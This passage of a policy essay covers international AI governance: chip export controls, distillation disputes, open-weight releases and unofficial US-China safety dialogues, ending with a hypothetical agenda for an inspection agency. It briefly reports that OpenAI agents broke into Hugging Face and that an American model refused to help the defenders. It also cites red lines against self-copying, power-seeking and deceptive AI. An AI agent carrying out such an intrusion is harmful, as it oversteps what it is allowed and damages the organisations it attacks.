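Private companies build most frontier models and know the most about them, so any inspection agency would need their help. They also have an interest in weak rules for themselves and strict ones for competitors. Forethought would let them buy only non-voting shares in its proposed project, partly to make the project more acceptable to governments.

The Paris declaration gives companies a more prominent place. Nine of them signed it alongside the nine national leaders: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Google, Meta and xAI did not sign, nor did any Chinese developer.

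The developers that signed the Paris Call committed to build ways of shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use. This would cover systems like the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, another signatory. But the developers agreed to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the declaration names nobody to judge what is appropriate and sets no penalty. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth. That criticism is fair on enforcement. The shutdown commitment would be worth more if companies let outsiders watch them test a shutdown.

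The International Labour Organization offers a precedent for giving companies a vote. Each country sends four delegates, two from the government, one for employers and one for workers, and each delegate votes separately. An AI body could give one vote to developers and another to independent researchers or the public. However, a Chinese developer would be unlikely to vote against its government, and an American one might also be reluctant to if it depended on government contracts.

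It would be safer to give companies seats on technical committees but no vote on the rules or on violations. They could explain which tests are practical and report incidents. Their home governments could require them by law to admit inspectors. Companies could pay for inspections through a fixed fee based on their computing power, so that none could threaten to withdraw its money after a bad result.

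## Chips, open-weight models and the sharing of benefits

Any agreement to limit frontier AI would have to include a trade. China wants access to foreign technology and an end to American export controls on advanced chips and chip-making equipment. Washington sees those controls as its main advantage and would hesitate to relax them before it knew whether China would accept inspections. The two governments have bargained over chips and minerals, but only as part of their trade war. Neither appears to have offered chips in return for restraint in AI.

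### What the United States allows

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2026 it loosened the rules by considering applications to sell NVIDIA's H200 case by case, but it did not extend the change to newer chips such as the B200. The H200 calculates about as fast as the H100 but has more memory. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and charged a 25 per cent tariff as the chips passed through the United States, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Each buyer could order up to 75,000 chips, as Stan (2026) reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. Ten full orders would be enough for 23 simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, if each run needs 32,000 chips for 90 days, as estimated earlier.

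Chinese companies have received far fewer, partly because Beijing restricts imports of the H200 to reduce its dependence on American technology. In November, AsiaOne reported that several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, while some 600,000 chips waited in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval. The 600,000 figure may be too high, or may include unsold chips. At $30,000 each, roughly the price of an H100, that many chips would be worth $18 billion, but NVIDIA's licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October were only $2.4 billion. NVIDIA has since stopped these shipments without explaining why.

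Chinese companies could also rent American chips in data centres abroad. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department issued a rule to limit this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will give Chinese companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 16,000 units, so the threshold is about 750 H100s. At 40 per cent of full speed, that many chips would complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 38 days, but a run of 10²⁶ would take more than ten years. Data centres that already exceed the threshold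 have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, where US officials see a high risk that buyers will pass them on to China. According to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), the rule exempts systems used by online retailers and social media companies. Chips used to recommend videos can often train language models too, so officials would have to check how the exempt systems are used. The Treasury, which leads the AI talks with China, wrote the rule with the National Security Council.

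### China's countermeasures

China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, as Global Times reported in *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

China's strongest countermeasures so far have been controls on minerals, above all rare earths, a group of 17 metals. Some of these metals go into the powerful magnets in electric cars and missiles. China refines more than 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Beijing began requiring licences for seven of them in April 2025. In October 2025 it announced much wider controls, which also covered foreign products made with Chinese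 rare earths. It suspended these for a year after Trump and Xi met in South Korea. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that the pause now runs until 10 January 2027. The April 2025 licence requirement still applies.

A week after threatening countermeasures, China chose not to escalate. It extended to 27 January a separate pause in its controls on sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, according to The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026). Because these extensions are short, the threat remains.

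Both countries' leverage weakens as they use it. Chip controls push China to make its own chips, and mineral controls push other countries to open mines and refineries. This gives both governments a reason to trade soon, while each still has something the other needs.

### Do the controls slow Chinese AI?

Chinese developers have said that US chip controls hold them back. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and that money had never been the obstacle. In its report on V3.2, a model from December 2025, DeepSeek wrote that the model had less general knowledge than leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. Liang would benefit if Washington lifted the controls, so his complaint is weaker evidence than the admission about V3.2. Companies rarely advertise their products' weaknesses.

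Opponents of the controls point to what Chinese companies have achieved despite them. DeepSeek trained V3 in about two months on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA had weakened to comply with the rules of the time. The best Chinese open-weight model now matches a closed model released only about three months earlier. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), Jensen Huang, who ran NVIDIA until November, called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", while supporters of strict controls wanted to deprive Chinese laboratories of compute. NVIDIA profits from these sales, so Huang's opinion is weak evidence of the controls' effect. Beijing's reluctance to import the H200 is more informative. China's leaders apparently think that independence is worth some delay, or that Chinese chips will soon be good enough.

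The three-month gap doesn't settle the question, because Chinese developers never had to work without American chips. The Korea Times reported that, before the November rule, billions of dollars' worth of restricted NVIDIA chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used. The gap might have been longer if the controls had worked as intended, and shorter if there had been none. A chip shortage can also limit how many customers a company can serve or how many experiments it can run, and the best model's test scores don't show this damage.

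The November rule will be a better test, if officials enforce it. The controls will look like a poor way to hold back China's best models if the gap is still about three months at the end of 2027, and much more effective if it has grown to six or nine months.

### The accusations of copying

Chinese companies may also have kept up partly through distillation, by training their models on the answers of stronger ones. This doesn't require the stronger model's weights, and it can transfer some of that model's abilities with much less compute than the original developer used. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which could easily pass for ordinary use. The US government made similar accusations against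 six firms in September, and China called the government's accusations groundless.

In 2025 DeepSeek had answered an earlier suspicion in more detail, writing that the basic training data for V3 came from ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of those pages contained answers from OpenAI's models, but DeepSeek said it had not added such answers deliberately. This is plausible because the web contains a lot of chatbot-written text, so a Chinese model's resemblance to an American one proves little. Account records are stronger evidence, but the accusers hold them. Critics of the American companies also say that the companies trained their own models on books and websites without the owners' permission.

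A neutral auditor could help resolve the factual dispute by examining the account records without publishing them. The governments would still have to agree on which uses of a model's answers are illegitimate. Distillation is also a safety concern for them, because a distilled model can acquire a dangerous ability without the original's safeguards.

### Chips in return for limits

The best-known proposal for a trade is *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), named after Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology. Member states would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits, and stop non-members from undercutting the rules, partly by controlling chips. O'Keefe wrote mainly about the United States and its allies. A version for China would let it buy more chips if it accepted verified limits on their use. The table compares this with two other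 trades.

| Trade | What the supplier gives up | What the recipient gives up | How the supplier could cheat | How the recipient could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for verified limits | Part of its lead in compute | Secrecy about data centres, and training above the limit | Delay deliveries, or add new controls after inspections begin | Move chips to hidden sites, or stock up and then leave |
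| Access to models for states that forgo frontier development | Exclusive use of its best models | A frontier programme of its own | Supply weaker models, or cut off access in a dispute | Distil the models, or train one in secret |
| A fund for poorer countries | Money | The freedom to host unregulated developers | Pay late, or attach political conditions | Take the money and ignore forbidden training runs |

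Atoms for Peace shows how a recipient can cheat. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium made with American heavy water in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Chips pose the same problem, because a government can expel inspectors in a day and keep everything it has bought.

Renting out compute would be safer for the supplier than selling chips. A cloud company can see how much compute each customer uses and can cut off anyone who breaks the rules. Chinese developers could, for example, train models under inspection in a Malaysian data centre. In 2026, however, American officials first licensed the sale of chips, which they cannot take back, and then restricted rental. China would also be wary of renting, because a hostile US administration could interrupt its companies' work at any time.

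Small deliveries would limit the risk for both sides. Washington could release 10,000 H100-class chips at a time, with each batch conditional on the latest inspection. If China diverted one batch, inspectors would have about 290 days to find the missing chips before those chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. China could suspend its mineral controls and bring them back if the deliveries stopped.

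The two sides would find it harder to agree on what China gets in return for accepting the limits. China has been turning away H200 chips, so it would probably ask for faster ones or the machines to make its own. With those machines, China could eventually do without American chips, and Washington would lose its means of enforcing the limits.

### Rewards for countries that hold back

An arrangement like the one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty would offer computing power or the best models to states that agreed not to develop frontier models. It might suit Brazil or Saudi Arabia, which would give up little because they are unlikely to be able to build such models soon, but China would have to close an existing programme. The recipients would also want the United States and China to promise restraint. Many non-nuclear states feel that the nuclear powers never kept their promise under the treaty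 to negotiate disarmament.

Open-weight models make this reward less valuable, because any country can download a model that is about three months behind the frontier without promising anything in return. The offer would have to include things that nobody can download, such as chips, electricity and training for engineers.

A fund could pay for some of these. In February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global AI fund of $3 billion to help developing countries with skills, data and computing power. That is only a quarter more than NVIDIA earned in three months from licensed sales to China, so the fund would pay for basic capacity but fall far short of funding a frontier programme.

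The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a useful precedent because its fund helps developing countries give up those chemicals by paying the extra cost of switching to substitutes. The treaty also gave them ten more years than rich countries to comply. Seven developed and seven developing countries run the fund, and a contested vote needs a majority in each group. An AI fund could copy this rule so that neither donors nor recipients controlled it alone. Most recipients have no frontier project to give up, but in return for funding they could promise not to host one without inspections.

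### Models that are already public

China presents open models as a public good. Xi told the Shanghai conference in July that countries must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing" (translated in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster 2026). Users can keep an open model whatever happens to its developer. Opponents object that a developer who discovers a danger can't fix or withdraw the copies people have downloaded.

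No institution could recall those copies either. It could ask websites and cloud companies to stop offering the model, but this would mostly inconvenience ordinary users, because a determined attacker would already have a copy. It could do more by protecting the likely targets. Testers could report software flaws the model finds to the software's maintainers, and companies that make DNA to order could screen their customers more carefully. Open-weight models have recently reached a given level of hacking ability six to seven months after closed ones. An institution could therefore warn defenders when the first closed model reaches a dangerous level, which would usually give them about half a year to prepare.

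Tests before publication would achieve more. Testers could retrain a model to remove its safeguards, as an attacker would, and measure what it can then do. Developers could also leave dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found that small models trained without texts on dangerous biology resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on such texts. The models could still use dangerous information that a user gave them, so this method works best against novices who don't know what to look for.

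Beijing's policy on publishing models is changing, though it has not stopped the releases. In July, officials discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai possible limits on overseas access to the most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Xi also called for "security and controllability" in his speech that month, and Webster judged in August that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance these aims with openness.

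In October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large language models. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites an account linked to state television, which said that foreigners could still use Chinese models online. The controls would cover transfers of the underlying technology, such as running a model on servers abroad. Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026) reports that the two companies had already registered to publish models openly and license them overseas, and that the same account said companies could carry on "as usual". In The Straits Times, Catherine Thorbecke's *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argued that Beijing was showing it could shut off the supply but had not yet done so. Moonshot AI's release of the Kimi K3.1 Pro weights on 4 November supports this reading.

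The United States has given up a legal means of reviewing model weights before they leave the country, while China may soon gain one. The November chip rule abolished an export category for weights, which the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and the Trump administration had never enforced, as Morrison Foerster notes. The Chinese proposal seems designed more to protect the country's own technology and security than to prevent misuse abroad. But Beijing could add a safety test to the registration process, such as whether a model helps novices make pathogens. Western governments could ask for this without asking China to stop publishing its models.

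## How Chinese and Western participants could discuss these bodies

An American official who suggested an inspection agency to Beijing would contradict the president. A Chinese official who offered access to a data centre would make a concession before getting anything in return. Private experts can discuss both ideas more freely. Diplomats call talks between officials Track 1, talks between private experts Track 2, and talks that include both groups Track 1.5.

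### What unofficial talks can do

R. David Edelman, a former American official, takes part in the talks on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have held for seven years. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), he says such talks explore ideas for policies, not the policies themselves, and leave governments with "total deniability". Experts can also do work officials have no time for, such as a 100-hour dialogue or a 50-page study.

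Experts in unofficial talks cannot commit their governments. If Chinese and American engineers agreed that inspectors could count the chips in a data centre, neither government would have to let an inspector in. Because governments can disown the talks, they can drop good ideas as easily as bad ones. It can also be hard to tell whether a participant is speaking personally or trying out an official position.

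The Pugwash conferences are a well-documented precedent. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War first met in 1957 in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia, and kept the name for later meetings. By 1962, American and Soviet negotiations on a nuclear test ban had stalled over inspections. An underground test can look like an earthquake on a seismograph, so the Americans wanted to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors, but the Soviet government regarded inspectors as spies. At a Pugwash conference in London that September, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic seismographs, or "black boxes", to reduce the need for inspections.

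In December, Nikita Khrushchev offered President Kennedy three such stations and two or three inspections a year. The United States wanted eight to ten inspections. The two governments never agreed on a number, and the treaty of August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground.

There is good evidence that the scientists influenced Khrushchev's offer, which closely matched the proposal they had made three months earlier. The evidence that they brought about the treaty is much weaker. The treaty did not cover the tests that the black boxes would have monitored, and both leaders had other reasons to sign, including the Cuban missile crisis and public alarm about radioactive fallout.

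The episode also shows why participants need a written record. Khrushchev believed that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had privately said two to four inspections would be enough. Kennedy replied that the only figure Dean had mentioned was eight to ten.

### The main dialogues

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) resemble Pugwash most closely. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua started them in 2023. The Safe AI Forum, which organises them, takes no money from AI companies. The table draws on the organisers' website, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, and on the London text in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

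| Meeting | What the signatories asked for |
|---|---|
| Near Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines against AI that copies or improves itself, seeks power, deceives its creators, helps build weapons of mass destruction or conducts cyberattacks |
| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency agreements and institutions, safety assurances from developers, and research on verification |
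| Shanghai, July 2025 | Red lines that others can verify, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification |
| London, April 2026 | Joint efforts against cyberattacks and biological misuse by non-state actors, including tests before release under a legal compact |

The red lines need more work before an inspector could use them. The first red line in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* forbids AI to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". If a manager starts an automated research project that runs for a month, governments would have to decide whether the manager has approved every improvement the project makes.

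The London statement is narrower and does not propose a new international body. Its signatories said the United States and China had a particular responsibility for coordination, and they wanted each leading country to build its own capacity for testing models. They also forecast that by April 2027, groups with minimal resources will have some of the hacking abilities that only states used to have.

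Focusing on criminals and terrorists may make agreement with Beijing easier. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) visited Shanghai's World AI Conference in July and gave somewhat different accounts of Chinese thinking in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. Alvin Graylin found that regulators were still mainly concerned with political content, and he expected proposals about loss of control to make little progress. Paul Triolo thought this was beginning to change and called Xi Jinping's remarks on safety groundbreaking.

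The Brookings-Tsinghua talks produced the glossaries described earlier and have continued through two changes of US president without depending on trust. Ryan Hass, another participant, recalls sudden progress after meetings that seemed to achieve nothing. Hass called the official AI talks of 2024 "shambolic" because the two governments arrived with different expectations of the agenda. Unofficial groups could help by drafting an agenda that both governments see beforehand.

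Singapore's meetings involve more companies and government institutes. The first, in April 2025, led to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), the second, in May 2026, had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They included staff of Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and of the British, Japanese and Korean safety institutes. None of the listed contributors is from CAISI, the American testing centre.

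The contributors agreed on research priorities and on ten principles for managing AI agents, such as being able to interrupt them. They also made society's resilience to AI failures and misuse a separate research field, because prevention had proved insufficient. An inspection agency could use this research, but the text is "not a policy document" and doesn't specify who would run any tests.

Concordia AI does much of the work between meetings. Its staff member Oskar Galeev was a lead writer of the 2026 Singapore text, and his colleague Brian Tse sat on the steering committee. The group also held a forum at the 2025 Shanghai conference and translates Chinese debates for foreign readers.

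General talks on US-China relations also cover AI. In October 2025, former officials and experts discussed semiconductors in Beijing and approved a joint text, the *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, 2025). Experts at another annual meeting, in May 2026, concluded that stabilising relations was the most realistic near-term aim (Thornton and Sparkman, *The U.S.-China Relationship Heads Toward Stabilization*, 2026). AI was also on the agenda that August, when Chinese government agencies met American participants, including the Asia Society, at a Track 1.5 meeting in Beijing (MLex, *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation*, 2026).

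### The Chinese counterpart to the safety institutes

Foreign safety institutes that want to talk to China usually have to deal with the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which debuted at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It is a network of eight founding institutions, including Tsinghua, Peking University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) explains that several groups in Beijing and Shanghai had competed to become the national institute. Forming a network meant the government did not have to choose one of them. CnAISDA's leaders credibly claim official support, but its exact relationship with the state is unclear.

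CAISI is an office of the US Commerce Department with its own testers, so a visitor can ask its staff directly about a model they have examined. CnAISDA would have to pass such a question to one of its members, but its leading figures may have better access to their government. They include Xue Lan, an adviser to China's State Council, and CnAISDA works closely with Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister.

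Triolo considers the Shanghai AI Laboratory perhaps the most capable Chinese tester of frontier models. It runs OpenCompass, a platform with hundreds of tests. Because it also builds its own models, rivals might hesitate to share theirs with it. Triolo found little public evidence that the laboratory can demand access to models from companies such as Alibaba or DeepSeek.

CnAISDA is good evidence that unofficial contacts can have an effect. Chinese experts attended Britain's AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the British and American governments announced their institutes, and China had a counterpart 15 months later. But Singer and colleagues think the Chinese government mainly wanted a place in international discussions. By mid-2025, they had not seen the network's work lead to strict safety tests for Chinese developers.

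The network now has regular foreign contacts. In July 2026, more than 70 people, including delegates from Britain, the Netherlands and the United States, attended its closed-door evening dialogue on frontier AI risks and critical infrastructure. They discussed test methods and whether countries could recognise each other's standards, according to Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). The organisers did not announce an agreement.

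### European, British and Canadian channels

Other governments can keep talking to China when its relations with the United States are bad. The European Union and China discussed AI at their High-Level Digital Dialogue in Beijing in September 2023, and France and China issued a joint declaration on AI in May 2024. Britain invited China to the Bletchley Park summit despite criticism and has hosted two of the five IDAIS meetings. Canada contributes mainly through its scientists, especially Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, Hinton has discussed AI safety privately with Chinese officials.

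Britain has the most technical experience to offer, because its AI Security Institute tests leading models. The institute could teach Chinese testers its methods and compare results with them on open-weight models, but it could not pass on what American companies had shown it in confidence. No European or Canadian government can promise access to an American data centre.

### Practical obstacles

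Participants first have to be able to meet in person. None of the five IDAIS meetings took place in the United States. In 2020, President Trump barred some Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering the United States if they had links to institutions that the US government associates with the Chinese military. In early 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. Meeting in a third country such as Singapore is easier for both sides, but researchers still can't attend if their employers refuse them permission to travel.

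American trade restrictions make technical discussions riskier. In 2025, the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a founding member of CnAISDA, on its Entity List, which restricts the technology that others may supply to listed organisations. It also listed Zhipu, now Z.ai, whose chief executive had signed the Beijing red lines. Under American export rules, explaining controlled technology to a foreigner can count as exporting it. Published information is generally exempt, so organisers can lower the risk by publishing technical papers before a meeting.

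Even cautious lawyers can misjudge these rules. In 2019, the engineers' association IEEE stopped Huawei employees from reviewing its papers, then reversed the decision within days, after the Commerce Department clarified the law. More recently, American officials used export rules to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5, according to the Asia Society. Chinese and American researchers could not have tested that model together while the ban applied. Chinese participants face legal risks too, since China widened its anti-espionage law in 2023 to cover documents and data related to national security.

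These pressures encourage people to say less than they know. Chinese university presidents are generally Communist Party officials, so an academic has reason not to contradict national policy in front of foreigners. An American tester who hopes for a government job may also avoid close contact with Beijing after seeing CAISI's new head lose the post because of earlier work for Anthropic. The effect is hard to measure because there is no record of what people chose not to say.

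The same people also attend many of the meetings. The IDAIS website lists 25 signatories in Beijing, 18 of whom signed again in Venice, and 11 people signed all of the first three statements. Seven of the 14 members of the 2026 Singapore steering committee had signed at least one. Familiarity helps people speak openly, but agreement among them is weak evidence of what security officials or sceptical engineers would accept. Organisers could reserve a third of the places for newcomers.

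Links to decision-makers are weaker than they appear from the guest lists. IDAIS organisers say that Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the 2024 red lines, but this does not commit anyone to them. Chinese contacts told Graylin that AI diplomacy had no figure like Henry Kissinger, with standing on both sides. Graylin adds that the United States lacks both the officials to carry out a technical arrangement and the domestic support to sustain it. Inviting an official from each government as an observer might help, although the experts would probably speak less freely.

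### An illustration: two days on an inspection agency

The agenda below is for a hypothetical meeting in Singapore between 12 Chinese and 12 Western experts. The opening positions are inferences from published views. Individuals would differ, especially on the Western side, since many European leaders are more open to an international body than the US government is.

| Session | Question | Paper prepared beforehand |
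|---|---|---|
| 1. Shared terms (first morning) | Which events count as a loss of control? | Twelve short cases in Chinese and English |
| 2. Incident reports (early afternoon) | What should one government tell the other within 24 hours? | A one-page form, completed for the Hugging Face break-in |
| 3. Joint tests (late afternoon) | Would two teams get the same result from the same open-weight model? | Scores from tests that both teams ran a month earlier |
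| 4. Inspection (second morning) | What could inspectors see in a data centre? | A plan of an imaginary site with 100,000 chips, and 15 possible checks |
| 5. Votes (second afternoon) | Who decides whether an inspection goes ahead? | One imaginary dispute, worked through under three voting rules |

In the first session, Chinese participants might want a broad meaning of human control. DigiChina's *Forum* describes an essay in the Communist Party's main theory journal that seems to use the term to include preserving human judgement and power. Western participants would probably mean only that people can correct or stop a system. Everyone would mark each of the 12 cases as covered or not, rather than draft a definition. If the teams agreed on eight, negotiators could put those eight into a draft and use the other four to identify words to avoid.

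Chinese participants could support incident reporting in principle, since Xi called in July for "early warning, and emergency response systems", as DW reported. But they would want equal obligations. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote in May that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that Washington defines alone, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Western participants would want reports to cover models that companies use only internally.

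The break-in at Hugging Face is a good test case because it involved both American and Chinese models. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack, and the defenders used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 after an American model refused to help, as Graylin and colleagues recount. Even if the teams don't agree on which incidents to report, they could list the facts that both would share within a day.

In the session on joint tests, Chinese participants might offer OpenCompass as a common platform. They might also argue, as several people told Graylin, that American chip controls leave their labs too little computing power for safety tests. Western participants would probably agree to compare harmless tests but refuse anything that would reveal the classified American hacking benchmark.

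The teams would then have to explain any difference in their scores. Suppose each drew 200 questions at random from the same large pool, and the model got 40 per cent right in one laboratory and 46 per cent in the other. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 23 per cent of the time. With 2,000 questions each, chance would almost never produce such a gap, so the teams would need to look for a difference in method. Finding that difference would be useful even if they couldn't agree on a pass mark.

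Private groups have done such work before governments were ready. In 1986, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organisation, worked with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near the main Soviet nuclear test site. The two governments made their own joint measurements in 1988.

The second morning would begin with the idea of an international standard for safety evaluation like the IAEA's. Several Chinese contacts told Graylin, without his asking, that they favoured one. This is encouraging, but they could have meant either common tests or foreign inspectors in Chinese data centres, and inspectors would be far harder to accept. Chinese participants would probably ask for equal access to American sites and relief from chip controls. American participants might ask how inspectors would find undeclared chips, and warn that their government would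 reject an inspection agency.

Each participant would privately mark the 15 checks as acceptable, acceptable only if the other country agreed to the same, or unacceptable. The organisers would publish only the totals for each side. If most participants on both sides accepted counting chips but rejected network monitors, engineers would know to redesign the monitors.

Both sides would probably open the last session by asking for a veto. The chair would then describe a suspicious data centre without naming the country, so that participants would have to consider both positions when choosing a voting rule. Once they learned whose data centre it was, they would say whether they still supported the rule. A useful result would be a short list of decisions that neither side needs to veto, such as scheduling routine visits.

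Before leaving, the participants would approve a single record in both languages that did not attribute remarks to individuals. Without it, two governments could receive different versions of the same conversation, as Khrushchev and Kennedy did. Each side would also name the officials it planned to brief.

### Whether to begin with the hardest question

There is a good case for discussing votes first. If neither country would ever allow an inspection it could not veto, years of work on definitions and tests might be wasted. Meetings on easier topics could also let governments claim progress while the technology advanced. The test-ban talks support this view. Scientists offered a better way to detect explosions, but the leaders still could not agree on the number of inspections.

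The 1963 treaty also supports the opposite view, because the two governments banned most kinds of tests by setting the hardest kind aside. *Moving beyond competition*, by Turobov, Coyle and Harding, similarly recommends starting in less sensitive fields, such as farming and health care, before moving to harder ones. Its evidence comes from 714 documents by the UN, NATO, the World Trade Organization and the OECD, which don't show whether cooperation on farming makes countries more willing to accept inspectors.

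The example leaves votes until later because the later sessions depend on the earlier ones. Participants need to know which events count as a "loss of control" before they decide who may order an inspection for one. They also need to know whether two teams can get the same test result before they let a result trigger a visit. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is an encouraging precedent for the early sessions because the two navies agreed on signals and safe behaviour without settling their wider rivalry.

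In a two-day meeting, this order delays the question of votes by only a day and a half. To further reduce the risk of wasted effort, the organisers could ask each participant beforehand, in confidence, what would make their government refuse all inspections. If the answers showed that no inspection would be acceptable, the group could spend the second day on incident reports and joint tests instead. Starting with the veto would make more sense at a summit, where participants have the authority to give it up.
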